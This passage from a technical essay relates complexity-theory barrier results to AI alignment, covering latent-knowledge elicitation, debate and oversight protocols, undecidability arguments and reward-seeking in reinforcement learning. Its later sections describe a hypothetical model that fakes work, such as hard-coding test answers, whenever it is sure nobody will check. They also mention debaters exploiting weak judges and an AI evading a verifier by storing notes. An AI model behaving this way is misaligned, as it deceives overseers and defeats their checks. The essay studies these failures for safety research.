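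It is still a barrier theorem, but for a narrow technique class, which consists of training strategies that select only for performance on questions people can check. It doesn't explain why ELK remains unsolved, because most of the failed proposals lie outside this class. The penalties, including those in the contest, were meant to favor the direct translator among reporters with equal scores.

The counterexamples to these penalties are stories about possible worlds. Many share the premise that the penalty for simulating a person is fixed, while the penalty for translation grows with the predictor. For a large or strange enough predictor, the simulator is then penalized less. Nobody has proved that this argument defeats every penalty in some precisely defined class, or shown that real predictors fit the premise. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues saw little reason to think they faced an insurmountable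 obstacle, and Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at about 50%.

Training might also find the direct translator without any penalty because of inductive bias, the tendency of a training process to find some of the functions that fit its data rather than others. The predictor has already inferred what is going on, so translating its results may be the most natural way to answer. But language models learn by predicting human writing, so predicting what a person would say is natural for them too.

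Friedl and colleagues call for experiments on this. In one example, a model learns from code that a human engineer can judge correctly, then must judge code with errors that the engineer would miss. A good result would be encouraging for similar tasks. It would be weaker evidence about models that know things nobody can check, because researchers need the right answers to score the test.

### Explanations and the no-coincidence conjecture

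Christiano and colleagues had hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. The center instead turned to the more basic problem of explaining why a neural network behaves as it does. On its website, the center described *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper about estimates that fall short of proof, as central to its approach to ELK. If we knew why the predictor normally expects the camera to show a diamond, we might notice when it expects this for a different reason, such as a screen in front of the lens. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of the center's researchers, says that nobody has been able to state this idea as a mathematical conjecture and that work on it is mostly on hold.

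In 2025 the center adopted a more concrete goal, described in *Competing with sampling*. It wants to learn about a network's outputs from its weights more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs. Its researchers can do this for the average output of simple networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure, and the center doesn't yet fully understand how to use that structure in even one nontrivial case.

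Christiano returned to lead the center in 2026, and *Returning to ARC* describes its plan as two bets. The first is that everything surprising about a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the computation, which Christiano gives less than an even chance. Most cryptographers believe a program can be disguised so well that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. This would limit any attempt to find hidden behavior by inspecting a finished model, so the center wants to record structure as training creates it. Christiano gives the center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

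The bet that explanations exist has a mathematical version, which the center published in 2025 as *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It builds on a suggestion by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. The conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which no gate ever turns two different inputs into the same output. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that some polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and a string of advice π, meets two conditions:

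- For every C that has the property, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π makes V accept.

For n = 10, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled all 30-bit strings at random, about 1,024 of these inputs would give outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that none would is about 1 in 10^445. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has the property, because its outputs for these inputs end in ten ones. This reason is visible in the circuit's wiring, and π could include it.

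The center chose this odd property after simpler ones failed. It first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could handle those without an explanation by trying a few random inputs.

The advice doesn't have to prove that C has the property, because V may accept some circuits that lack it. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that no-answers to NP problems also have short certificates. The connection is that any circuit D with n inputs can be turned into a reversible circuit that leaves its last n bits alone when D outputs 1 and flips them all when D outputs 0. The new circuit has the property exactly when no input makes D output 1.

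*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) bring the conjecture closer to AI by proposing random neural networks as a setting for it. They prove that very wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when their activation function, the nonlinear step at each unit, averages zero on normally distributed inputs. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, averages about 0.4, so it meets this condition only if that average is subtracted.

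A refutation would show that, for every efficient verifier, either some circuit has the property but no short explanation that the verifier accepts, or the verifier accepts explanations for more than 1% of random circuits. This would be a barrier to the center's approach. The technique class would be methods that need a short, efficiently checkable explanation for every surprising behavior. The center has written that a refutation might lead it to change direction. But trained networks could all have explanations even if some circuits do not, and penalties on reporters don't depend on the conjecture.

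An unconditional refutation would be very hard to find. If P = NP, a verifier could check the property directly, without advice, and the conjecture would be true as long as at most 1% of random circuits have the property, which Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the center, considers very likely. If he is right, refuting the conjecture would prove P ≠ NP, so it would run into all the barriers to doing so. A refutation that assumes the security of some cryptography, as the natural proofs barrier does, seems more realistic. A proof may be out of reach too. The center suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of set theory, because it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property purely by chance.

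## Debate before a human judge: relativization applied to an alignment method

Debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two models argue for different answers, a person decides who won, and the winner gets the reward. Much of the theory comes from research on interactive proofs, and relativization determines which of those theorems carry over to a human judge.

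### How a debate narrows a dispute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument until they reach a statement that the judge can assess.

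They also describe a debate about how many primes there are in a range. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are only 6. In each round she has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong.

| Range | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
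| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that the counts add up and that 15 is 3·5, so Alice loses. If the counts for two halves add up to a false total, at least one of them must be false. For the numbers up to 2^100, the debate takes 100 rounds, and the judge still tests only one number.

Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play gives the right answer. The proof translates the question into a statement such as "there is an x such that for every y there is a z ...". Alice chooses values for the "there is" variables and Bob chooses values for the "for every" variables, in the order they appear. The judge then checks whether the formula holds for those values. If the statement is true, Alice can win whatever Bob does.

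Optimal play can require unlimited computing power, so the theorem is only an analogy for real debates. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call an empirical question.

### Why a person enters the proof as an oracle

Since IP = PSPACE, a judge could in principle decide the same problems by questioning one untrusted model. That would be safer, because debate works only if one side argues for the truth. But the sum-check protocol ends with the verifier evaluating a formula at a point like (5, 3). Suppose a step in the computation depends on whether a medical study has a clear flaw. We can encode the study as 0s and 1s and show it to an expert, but we can't show the expert a study whose bits are 5 and 3. Nobody has a formula for the expert's judgment, so we can't turn that judgment into a polynomial.

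The theory therefore treats human judgment as an oracle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras write in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the main theorems about interactive proofs "are actually false" once computations can consult an oracle. More exactly, IP = PSPACE fails for some oracles, including nearly all random ones, and holds for others. Nobody knows which kind human judgment is, so a designer who assumes nothing about the judge needs a theorem that holds for every oracle.

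Debate reverses the usual role of relativization. Researchers working on P versus NP want methods that fail with some oracles, and those oracles are only a thought experiment, whereas the black box in debate is part of the system.

The debate theorem does relativize. If the formula includes questions for a person, the debaters still take turns choosing values for the variables, and every variable ends up as 0 or 1, so the judge can ask the questions as they stand. In the sum-check protocol, the verifier catches a lie by checking a random point, whereas in a debate the opponent has to find it.

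### Debaters with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen and colleagues replaced the 2018 debaters, which had unlimited computing power, with debaters that run in polynomial time. They model a task as a plan with T steps, some of which require a human judgment. In the simplest protocol, Alice records every step, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

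The figures below omit constant factors. S is the memory the plan uses, and l is the length of a question to a person. Cross-examination lets the participants question independent copies of a debater and lets the judge read only selected parts of the record.

| Setting | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Fixed answers, cross-examination | T log T | l log T | constant |
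| Varying answers, cross-examination | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The last row allows people to disagree with one another. Alice might say that 3/4 of experts would call a study flawed, and if Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of experts. K measures how sensitive the plan is to the chance of a "yes" to each question. If each of these chances shifts by at most ε, the plan's chance of accepting shifts by less than Kε. For a plan that accepts only if 1,000 separate answers are all "yes", K can be about 1,000. The protocol saves human judgments only if K is well below √T.

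A constant number of judgments can still be large. For K = 1, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million answers on a single disputed step. The version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in Lean has different constants, and a tighter analysis might lower the figure substantially.

The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately and that the honest debater can write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. It covers random variation in people's answers but leaves systematic errors as an open problem.

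### Flaws that neither debater can find

An AI system may reach a conclusion through a short argument that people can't follow, while the version they could check is far too long to write. Suppose the system takes 1,000 steps, each of which expands into 1,000 steps that people can judge. The full record has a million steps. If Bob first picks one of the system's steps and Alice expands only that one, the record has 2,000 steps, but Bob has to know which step to pick.

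Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that debaters often don't know which part of a flawed argument is false. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has factored. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime without finding a factor. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime, divide the numbers from 2 up to its square root into two ranges, and say that neither contains a factor. One of these two claims is false. If the honest debater could always tell which, they could find the factor in about 1,024 rounds of halving, so picking the right range is as hard as factoring.

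The honest debater can only say that the argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. The judge would find no errors in almost any sample of steps from either argument.

Barnes and Christiano first met the problem in debates between people about physics questions, such as how a ball on a string moves. They describe how a dishonest debater can construct such an argument by picking a subclaim that supports the wrong answer and has about a 50% chance of being true, arguing for it, and repeating this many times. Some of the subclaims will be false, but the debater doesn't need to know which. Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and concluded that debate might be reliable only for arguments that are small, or that stay correct unless they contain many flaws.

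*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models the problem with a second oracle, which represents what the AI knows and sometimes answers "I don't know". When it does, Alice can supply the missing answers herself and make exactly one of them false. Bob then has to check every step, so the debate no longer saves any work.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw:

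1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the right answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims' answers. Alice gains if these new estimates show that his earlier one was off in the direction she predicted, and loses if they point the other way.
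4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the process repeats. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose a false conclusion depends on 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 99% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice chooses is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point. If she hides a flaw the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to a hundredth of a point, so she gains almost nothing from the hidden flaw.

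But Bob could give the same estimates if all 100 subclaims were true, and each would again be off by only one point, so an honest Alice would also gain almost nothing. The protocol therefore needs arguments that don't depend on every subclaim. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 99 studies support it. If 66 do, reversing the conclusion requires overturning 17 of them, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 do, overturning any one of them is enough, so ρ is 50. A mathematical proof that needs all 100 of its steps has a ρ of 100.

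Let d be the number of levels in the argument. If Alice is honest and has a stable argument whose subclaims she can answer, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average payoff to p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the fraction of questions she answers correctly and η can be any small positive number. Only the first guarantee requires stability. Without it, the protocol may reject a true claim, but Bob can still defeat false ones.

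This is progress on the obfuscated arguments problem, but the guarantee has limits. Bob's strategy takes on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² steps for questions of length n, and the factor 2^(3q) is about a billion for 10 subclaims and about 10^89 for 99. The proof also shows only that the strategy exists. It constructs the strategy using the true answers, so training would have to find it another way. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one.

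The original preprint also had an error in its main theorem. Its definition of stability used conditional probabilities, but the proof needs the overall probability of each subclaim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and joined as coauthors.

### A limit on protocols that only ask questions

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice gives an answer for each subclaim. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument. Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug, but most of the 99 do not. At least 17 of her 66 claims must then be false, so Bob has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of picking a false one, even if he can't tell which they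 are.

With d levels, Bob exposes a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 1 in 1,024, so he will very likely succeed within a few thousand repetitions. Checking the whole argument would mean examining 99^5 final claims, or about 9.5 billion. Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Their bound applies to arguments in which every step has sensitivity at least ρ and all the final questions are different. If Bob and the judge together consult human judgment m times, then some change to the answers reverses the conclusion but changes their chance of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d. In the example, they need at least 820 consultations to be right 90% of the time with both the original and the changed answers. The proof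 finds a set of questions that they rarely ask but whose answers, if changed, would reverse the conclusion. Baker, Gill and Solovay's separating oracle likewise relied on strings that the program had not queried.

The bound also counts each time Bob predicts a human judgment himself. It therefore doesn't contradict the 2023 protocol, where the judge asks a single question but Bob may have to go through the entire record.

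This is a barrier theorem with a clear technique class: protocols that check such an argument and use human judgment only by asking for answers. A better protocol would have to use information about how people reach those answers. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment, but they leave open other ways of relaxing the assumption.

### Proofs from a single AI system

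Debate needs an honest opponent, and several papers from 2026 try to do without one. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) starts from a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-prover protocol works for all computations with an oracle. If the output depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

Chen, Kalai and Xi restrict the problem to robust computations, whose output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. The prover supplies a claimed answer to every oracle query in the computation. With those answers filled in, the computation no longer needs the oracle, so the algebraic methods work again. The verifier then checks a random sample of the answers against the real oracle. If more than 5% of the answers must be wrong to produce a false result, 60 random checks miss every wrong answer less than 5%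 of the time.

Proof methods that don't relativize can still be used for the parts of a computation that involve no human judgment. Chen, Kalai and Xi report that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute considers interactive-proof results relevant to AI safety only if they relativize. That requirement is sensible for a complete protocol, but not for each of its components.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, made such a protocol more efficient by restoring the AI to a saved state before each question, so that it can't adapt its answer to earlier questions. In a test, the verifier typically asked about 76 questions, whereas running the largest computation directly would have taken 67 million. The oracle was a program that classifies handwritten digits, not a person. The protocol's guarantee fails if the AI can store notes somewhere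 the verifier doesn't reset.

Another option is to change the oracle. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) has the oracle attach a digital signature to every answer. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, a single prover can then convince a fast verifier of the result of any computation that uses this oracle, whether or not the computation is robust. But if the oracle is a person, that person still has to answer every query in the computation and sign each answer, so the method saves time only for the verifier.

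### Experiments, and what relativization leaves open

The first experiment, in 2018, used a judge that classified handwritten digits from six pixels, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Later results have been mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the finding in its title. It also describes earlier work in which short debates did not help judges answer questions about long texts, and a study in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. By contrast, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found less reward hacking with debate than with ordinary training on AI feedback.

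Relativization rules out proofs that would carry a theorem like IP = PSPACE over to a judge about whom we assume nothing, but it doesn't predict any of these results. Real people are not arbitrary oracles. For example, they tend to give similar answers to similar questions. A method could work because of such regularities even if nobody can state them precisely enough to prove that it works.

Relativization also does not explain the obfuscated arguments problem. The RSA-2048 example involves no human judgment, and the difficulty comes from the debaters' limited computing power.

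A theorem that does relativize holds for every oracle, including a judge who is consistently wrong. In these theorems, the "correct" answer is the one that follows from the judge's own answers to all the questions in the computation, so it may be false. If experts share a mistaken belief about what makes a study flawed, a debate that works perfectly will reproduce their mistake.

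## How a barrier for an alignment problem could be sought

The limit that Li and colleagues proved for debate covers one exactly defined family of protocols. Several other papers make the much broader claim that no method can guarantee the safety of advanced AI. Most of their arguments have the same gap, which is that they concern every possible program, whereas builders choose which program to verify and use.

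### What Rice's theorem rules out

Under Rice's theorem, which dates from 1953, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The argument for safety is short:

1. Suppose someone has a perfect safety checker. Take any program M and any input x.
2. Write a new program that runs M on x, ignores the result and then sends a harmful command.
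3. The new program is harmful exactly when M halts on x.
4. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of limits on AI and traces two of them to this theorem: nobody can always recognize a superintelligence's harmful intent in advance, and nobody can verify the behavior of every intelligent agent.

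One response is to allow only finite programs that are sure to halt, since a checker could in principle try every case. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concedes that this works for a single fixed system, though it may take impractically long. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a property holds across all finite systems.

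Neither theorem rules out verifying a particular program. For example, if a program's last step replaces any output other than "yes" or "no" with "no", anyone who reads that step can see that the program can't send a harmful command. A checker that sometimes returns "don't know" is still useful, because builders can discard any program that gets that result.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers programs that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a program will stay safe after its next change. This theorem is sound, but it doesn't imply Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that we can certify lasting safety only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute.

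For example, call a program safe if it always gives an answer and the answer is always even. Let each update add 2 to the program's answer on input 0. If its answer on input 1 isn't 0, the update also adds 1 to its answers on all the other inputs. A program that starts by answering 0 to everything changes at every update, yet its answers provably stay even forever. The same rule makes a program that always answers 2 unsafe, so the theorem applies to the rule.

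### The worst input and the worst system

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives five arguments, each meant to show that alignment is impossible. The one closest to complexity theory concerns how much computation it takes to check that a system is safe. For any logical formula, one can build a system that acts safely on an input exactly when the input, read as a list of truth values, satisfies the formula. The system is safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true. A polynomial-time checker for all such systems would therefore imply P = NP.

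Hard cases like this might be rare in practice. Yao replies that a capable AI looks for edge cases, so it will find the worst input, which is a good reason to demand safety on every input. But the difficulty of checking comes from the worst system, one built around a hard formula, and nobody has to build that system. Training could still produce a model that is just as hard to check, such as one whose harmful behavior depends on a secret cryptographic key. Builders who insisted on proof would then have to reject the model, perhaps losing a lot of capability.

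Another of the five arguments is that safe settings of a neural network's parameters have zero volume, so training will almost never find one. This is false even for a network with one unit. Let the unit output wx + b when that is positive and 0 otherwise, let x lie between 0 and 1, and count any positive output as harmful. If w and b range from −2 to 2, the network is safe whenever b and w + b are both at most 0, which is true for 3/8 of the settings.

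Brcic and Yampolskiy draw more cautious conclusions than the titles of the results they survey suggest. They write that some of the theorems are too specific or rest on hidden assumptions, and that probabilistic guarantees are still possible. They also observe that Yampolskiy's proof that perfect explicit control of AI is impossible applies to controlling people, and even to self-control. Because the proof also covers these cases, it can't explain what is difficult about AI in particular.

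### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Rice's theorem also applies to ordinary software, which engineers verify anyway. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code for 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years.

The proofs cover 239 entry points, which are places where a test program feeds data into a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they apply to inputs under 64 megabytes in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them one by one. A proof can cover them all because it follows the structure of the code.

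OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs. The undecidability arguments leave out this freedom of builders to change a program that is unsafe or too hard to verify.

Learned systems, however, are much harder to specify. "The program doesn't crash" has an exact meaning, and according to OpenNET, the project obtained its specifications by automatically converting existing tests. No existing test defines acting in people's interests for an AI system. A network's weights also lack the readable structure that can be used in a proof about code.

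Even with a specification, people have to check that it means what they intended. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company verified the mathematics of one of its own papers. A mistake in the part that people had to take on trust made one theorem weaker than intended. So verifying a learned system faces serious obstacles, but undecidability isn't the main one.

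### What a barrier would need

A barrier theorem for alignment would need three things:

1. **An exact goal.** It has to require usefulness as well as safety, because a system that never does anything is usually safe.
2. **An exactly defined class of methods.** The class should contain the methods people have already tried, or the theorem won't explain why they failed.
3. **A model world in which every method in the class fails.** It can also be a pair of worlds that no method in the class can tell apart, like the two oracles for P versus NP.

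Existing work usually has some of these but not all. Soares and colleagues used five conditions for corrigibility as their goal, but they did not define the "simple" combinations of utility functions that they suspected would fail. The builder–breaker game of Christiano and colleagues includes model worlds but does not specify a class of methods.

A theorem with all three parts could still fail to explain a lack of progress. Whether it explains it depends on what people tried and what other methods were available, as with matrix multiplication and prime gaps.

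### A candidate: methods that see only behavior in training

We can treat an AI system as a rule that assigns an action to every situation, where the situation includes everything the system has seen so far. Let T be the set of situations that developers can create during training and testing. A behavior-only method presents situations from T one at a time, observes what the system does, and then accepts or rejects it. The method can choose each situation based on the system's earlier actions and can make random choices, but it can't look inside the system. The goal is to accept systems that are useful and never cause a catastrophe, and to reject systems that would cause one.

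This class includes human ratings, benchmarks, automated graders and attempts to provoke bad behavior. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) similarly models selection using only how often each action earns a reward in each situation, regardless of who judges it or by what criteria.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example that suggests the two model worlds. A coding model notices that it could pass its tests by hard-coding the expected answers. It expects a grader to catch this, so it does the task properly. Nobody could distinguish it from a model that simply wants to do the task by looking at behavior alone.

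In one world, training has produced model A, which always does the work properly. In the other, it has produced model B, which does the work properly unless it is sure nobody will check. Assume that developers can't create a situation in T where B is sure of this, and that after release B will be sure of it at least once on a task where faked work would be catastrophic, such as a safety test for a power plant.

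1. The method picks its first situation before it has seen any actions, so the choice doesn't depend on which model it faces. A and B act the same way in it.
2. The method has now seen the same thing in both worlds. It therefore chooses its next situation in the same way, or with the same probabilities, and A and B again act alike. This continues until the method stops.
3. So the method accepts A and B with the same probability p.
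4. In A's world it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and in B's world with probability p. In at least one of them, it does no better than a coin flip.

The argument has the same form as the ones about preferences and latent knowledge. Another version works even if developers can create the dangerous situation. Yao proves that for any finite set of tests, some system passes them all but is catastrophic on another input. If inputs are 100 bits long and only one triggers the harm, a million random tests have less than a 1 in 10^24 chance of finding it.

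*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes the practical problem without a theorem. An AI has to behave well on "dangerous inputs", where it could go rogue and succeed, but developers have strong reasons not to create those situations just to see what happens.

### Weak points of the candidate

The proof assumes that training could produce model B. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) examines how much depends on such an assumption. In its model, someone trains an agent in some states, and the agent follows its own updated bias in all the others. If the bias can take any form, what the agent learns in the trained states has no value elsewhere. When the possible biases are more limited, training can generalize, and the best plan over-corrects the agent in the trained states. The candidate barrier likewise depends on allowing any behavior outside T.

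Experiments on whether models like B occur have given mixed results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The results don't conflict, since the models and their training differ, but they suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably produce B.

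That test is also outside the class, because it changes what a model believes and then checks how its behavior changes. A and B act alike in T, but they may respond differently to further training. To cover such tests, the theorem would need a model B that also imitates A's response to every kind of retraining, which is much harder to justify. The class also leaves out many of the failed proposals for eliciting latent knowledge, as well as interpretability, which examines a network's internal calculations.

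Developers could also get around the barrier by checking work after release. If they audit a random 1% of it, B can never be sure that nobody will check. But if B fakes results whenever a check is merely unlikely, the audits will catch it only after about 100 fakes on average. This is good enough for ordinary code, but not where one failure would be a catastrophe.

### Could a theory of reinforcement learning host a barrier?

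A stronger barrier would have to show that training tends to produce systems like B, not just assume that it could. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a possible setting for this. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

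A much simpler model of selection shows what a barrier here might look like. Suppose 1% of a model's responses come from a motive like A's, 4% from a motive like B's, and 95% from neither. Each round of training multiplies each share by the average reward it earns, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Responses from either motive earn an average reward of 0.9, and the rest earn 0.6. After ten rounds, A's motive accounts for 15% of responses and B's for 60%.

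Both shares have grown fifteenfold, so B's is still four times as large as A's. As long as the two motives lead to the same actions in training, no reward based only on those actions can change that ratio. This is a small barrier theorem whose technique class is all such reward functions.

It doesn't cover methods that change the starting shares. If A's motive started at 4% and B's at 1%, A's would end up at 60%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports simulations that keep the reward function fixed but vary how common a trait is at the start and how strongly it correlates with good answers. Both affect how the trait's frequency changes, and a trait that never appears can't spread. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also focuses on the model's state before heavy reinforcement learning begins.

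An AI that starts training with good motives may not keep them if another motive earns more reward. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training is varied enough.

The bigger difficulty is that real networks don't have separate shares for separate motives. The same weights produce every response, so reinforcing one response changes others, and two motives that receive equal reward can grow at different rates. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, but the equation doesn't rule this out. It is an accounting identity that splits a change in a trait's average into parts, so it holds however training turns out.

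A barrier theorem would need an extra assumption, supported by experiments, that limits how differently such motives can grow. Apollo Research provides quantities that researchers could use to state and test such an assumption. The framework could therefore plausibly support a conditional barrier, similar to the natural proofs barrier, which depends on a cryptographic assumption.

### Whether the search is worth the effort

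The post *if we had known the atmosphere would ignite* makes the most ambitious case for seeking a proof that alignment is impossible. It imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had calculated that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and proposes a prize of perhaps $10 million for an impossibility proof. The post argues that a clear proof would greatly strengthen efforts to regulate AI companies. If no proof exists, the prize would go unpaid, and the search might still reveal how alignment could work.

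Karl von Wendt, a German science-fiction writer who blogs about AI risk, agrees that a proof would help but expects it to change little, because it would have to assume something like superintelligence, which people could dismiss as science fiction. He seems right about the political effect, but researchers who already accept the assumptions could still use the proof to decide what to work on.

The relativization barrier helped redirect complexity theorists toward circuits. In alignment, Christiano uses counterexamples to decide which approaches to pursue, and Nayebi uses communication bounds for the same purpose. Brcic and Yampolskiy go further and call impossibility theorems the most prudent approach to long-term AI safety.

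The main argument against the search is that alignment has no agreed formal statement, whereas P versus NP had one before anyone looked for barriers. The post lists definitions of "alignment" and "AGI" as prerequisites for the prize. Vanessa Kosoy works on this earlier step in her learning-theoretic research agenda, where she looks for mathematical definitions of agents and goals that would allow proofs about how well an agent learns. If a barrier theorem came before such definitions, people could reasonably say it was about the wrong problem.

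A barrier can also discourage work that would have succeeded. Arora came to think that the natural proofs barrier had done this in circuit complexity. The risk is greater in alignment because the worst cases in a theorem may never occur in practice. For example, Model B is possible, but developers might never train such a model.

Engineering might also succeed without proof. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how AI agents developed training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced all ten. They also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours.

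Chen and colleagues chose these failures because benchmarks can measure them, and contrast them with problems that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. Their evidence, which comes from behavior that developers can observe, is a good reason to expect engineering to fix the failures that show up in tests. But Model B would pass the same tests, so for that case developers would need either a method outside the behavior-only class or evidence that training doesn't produce such models.
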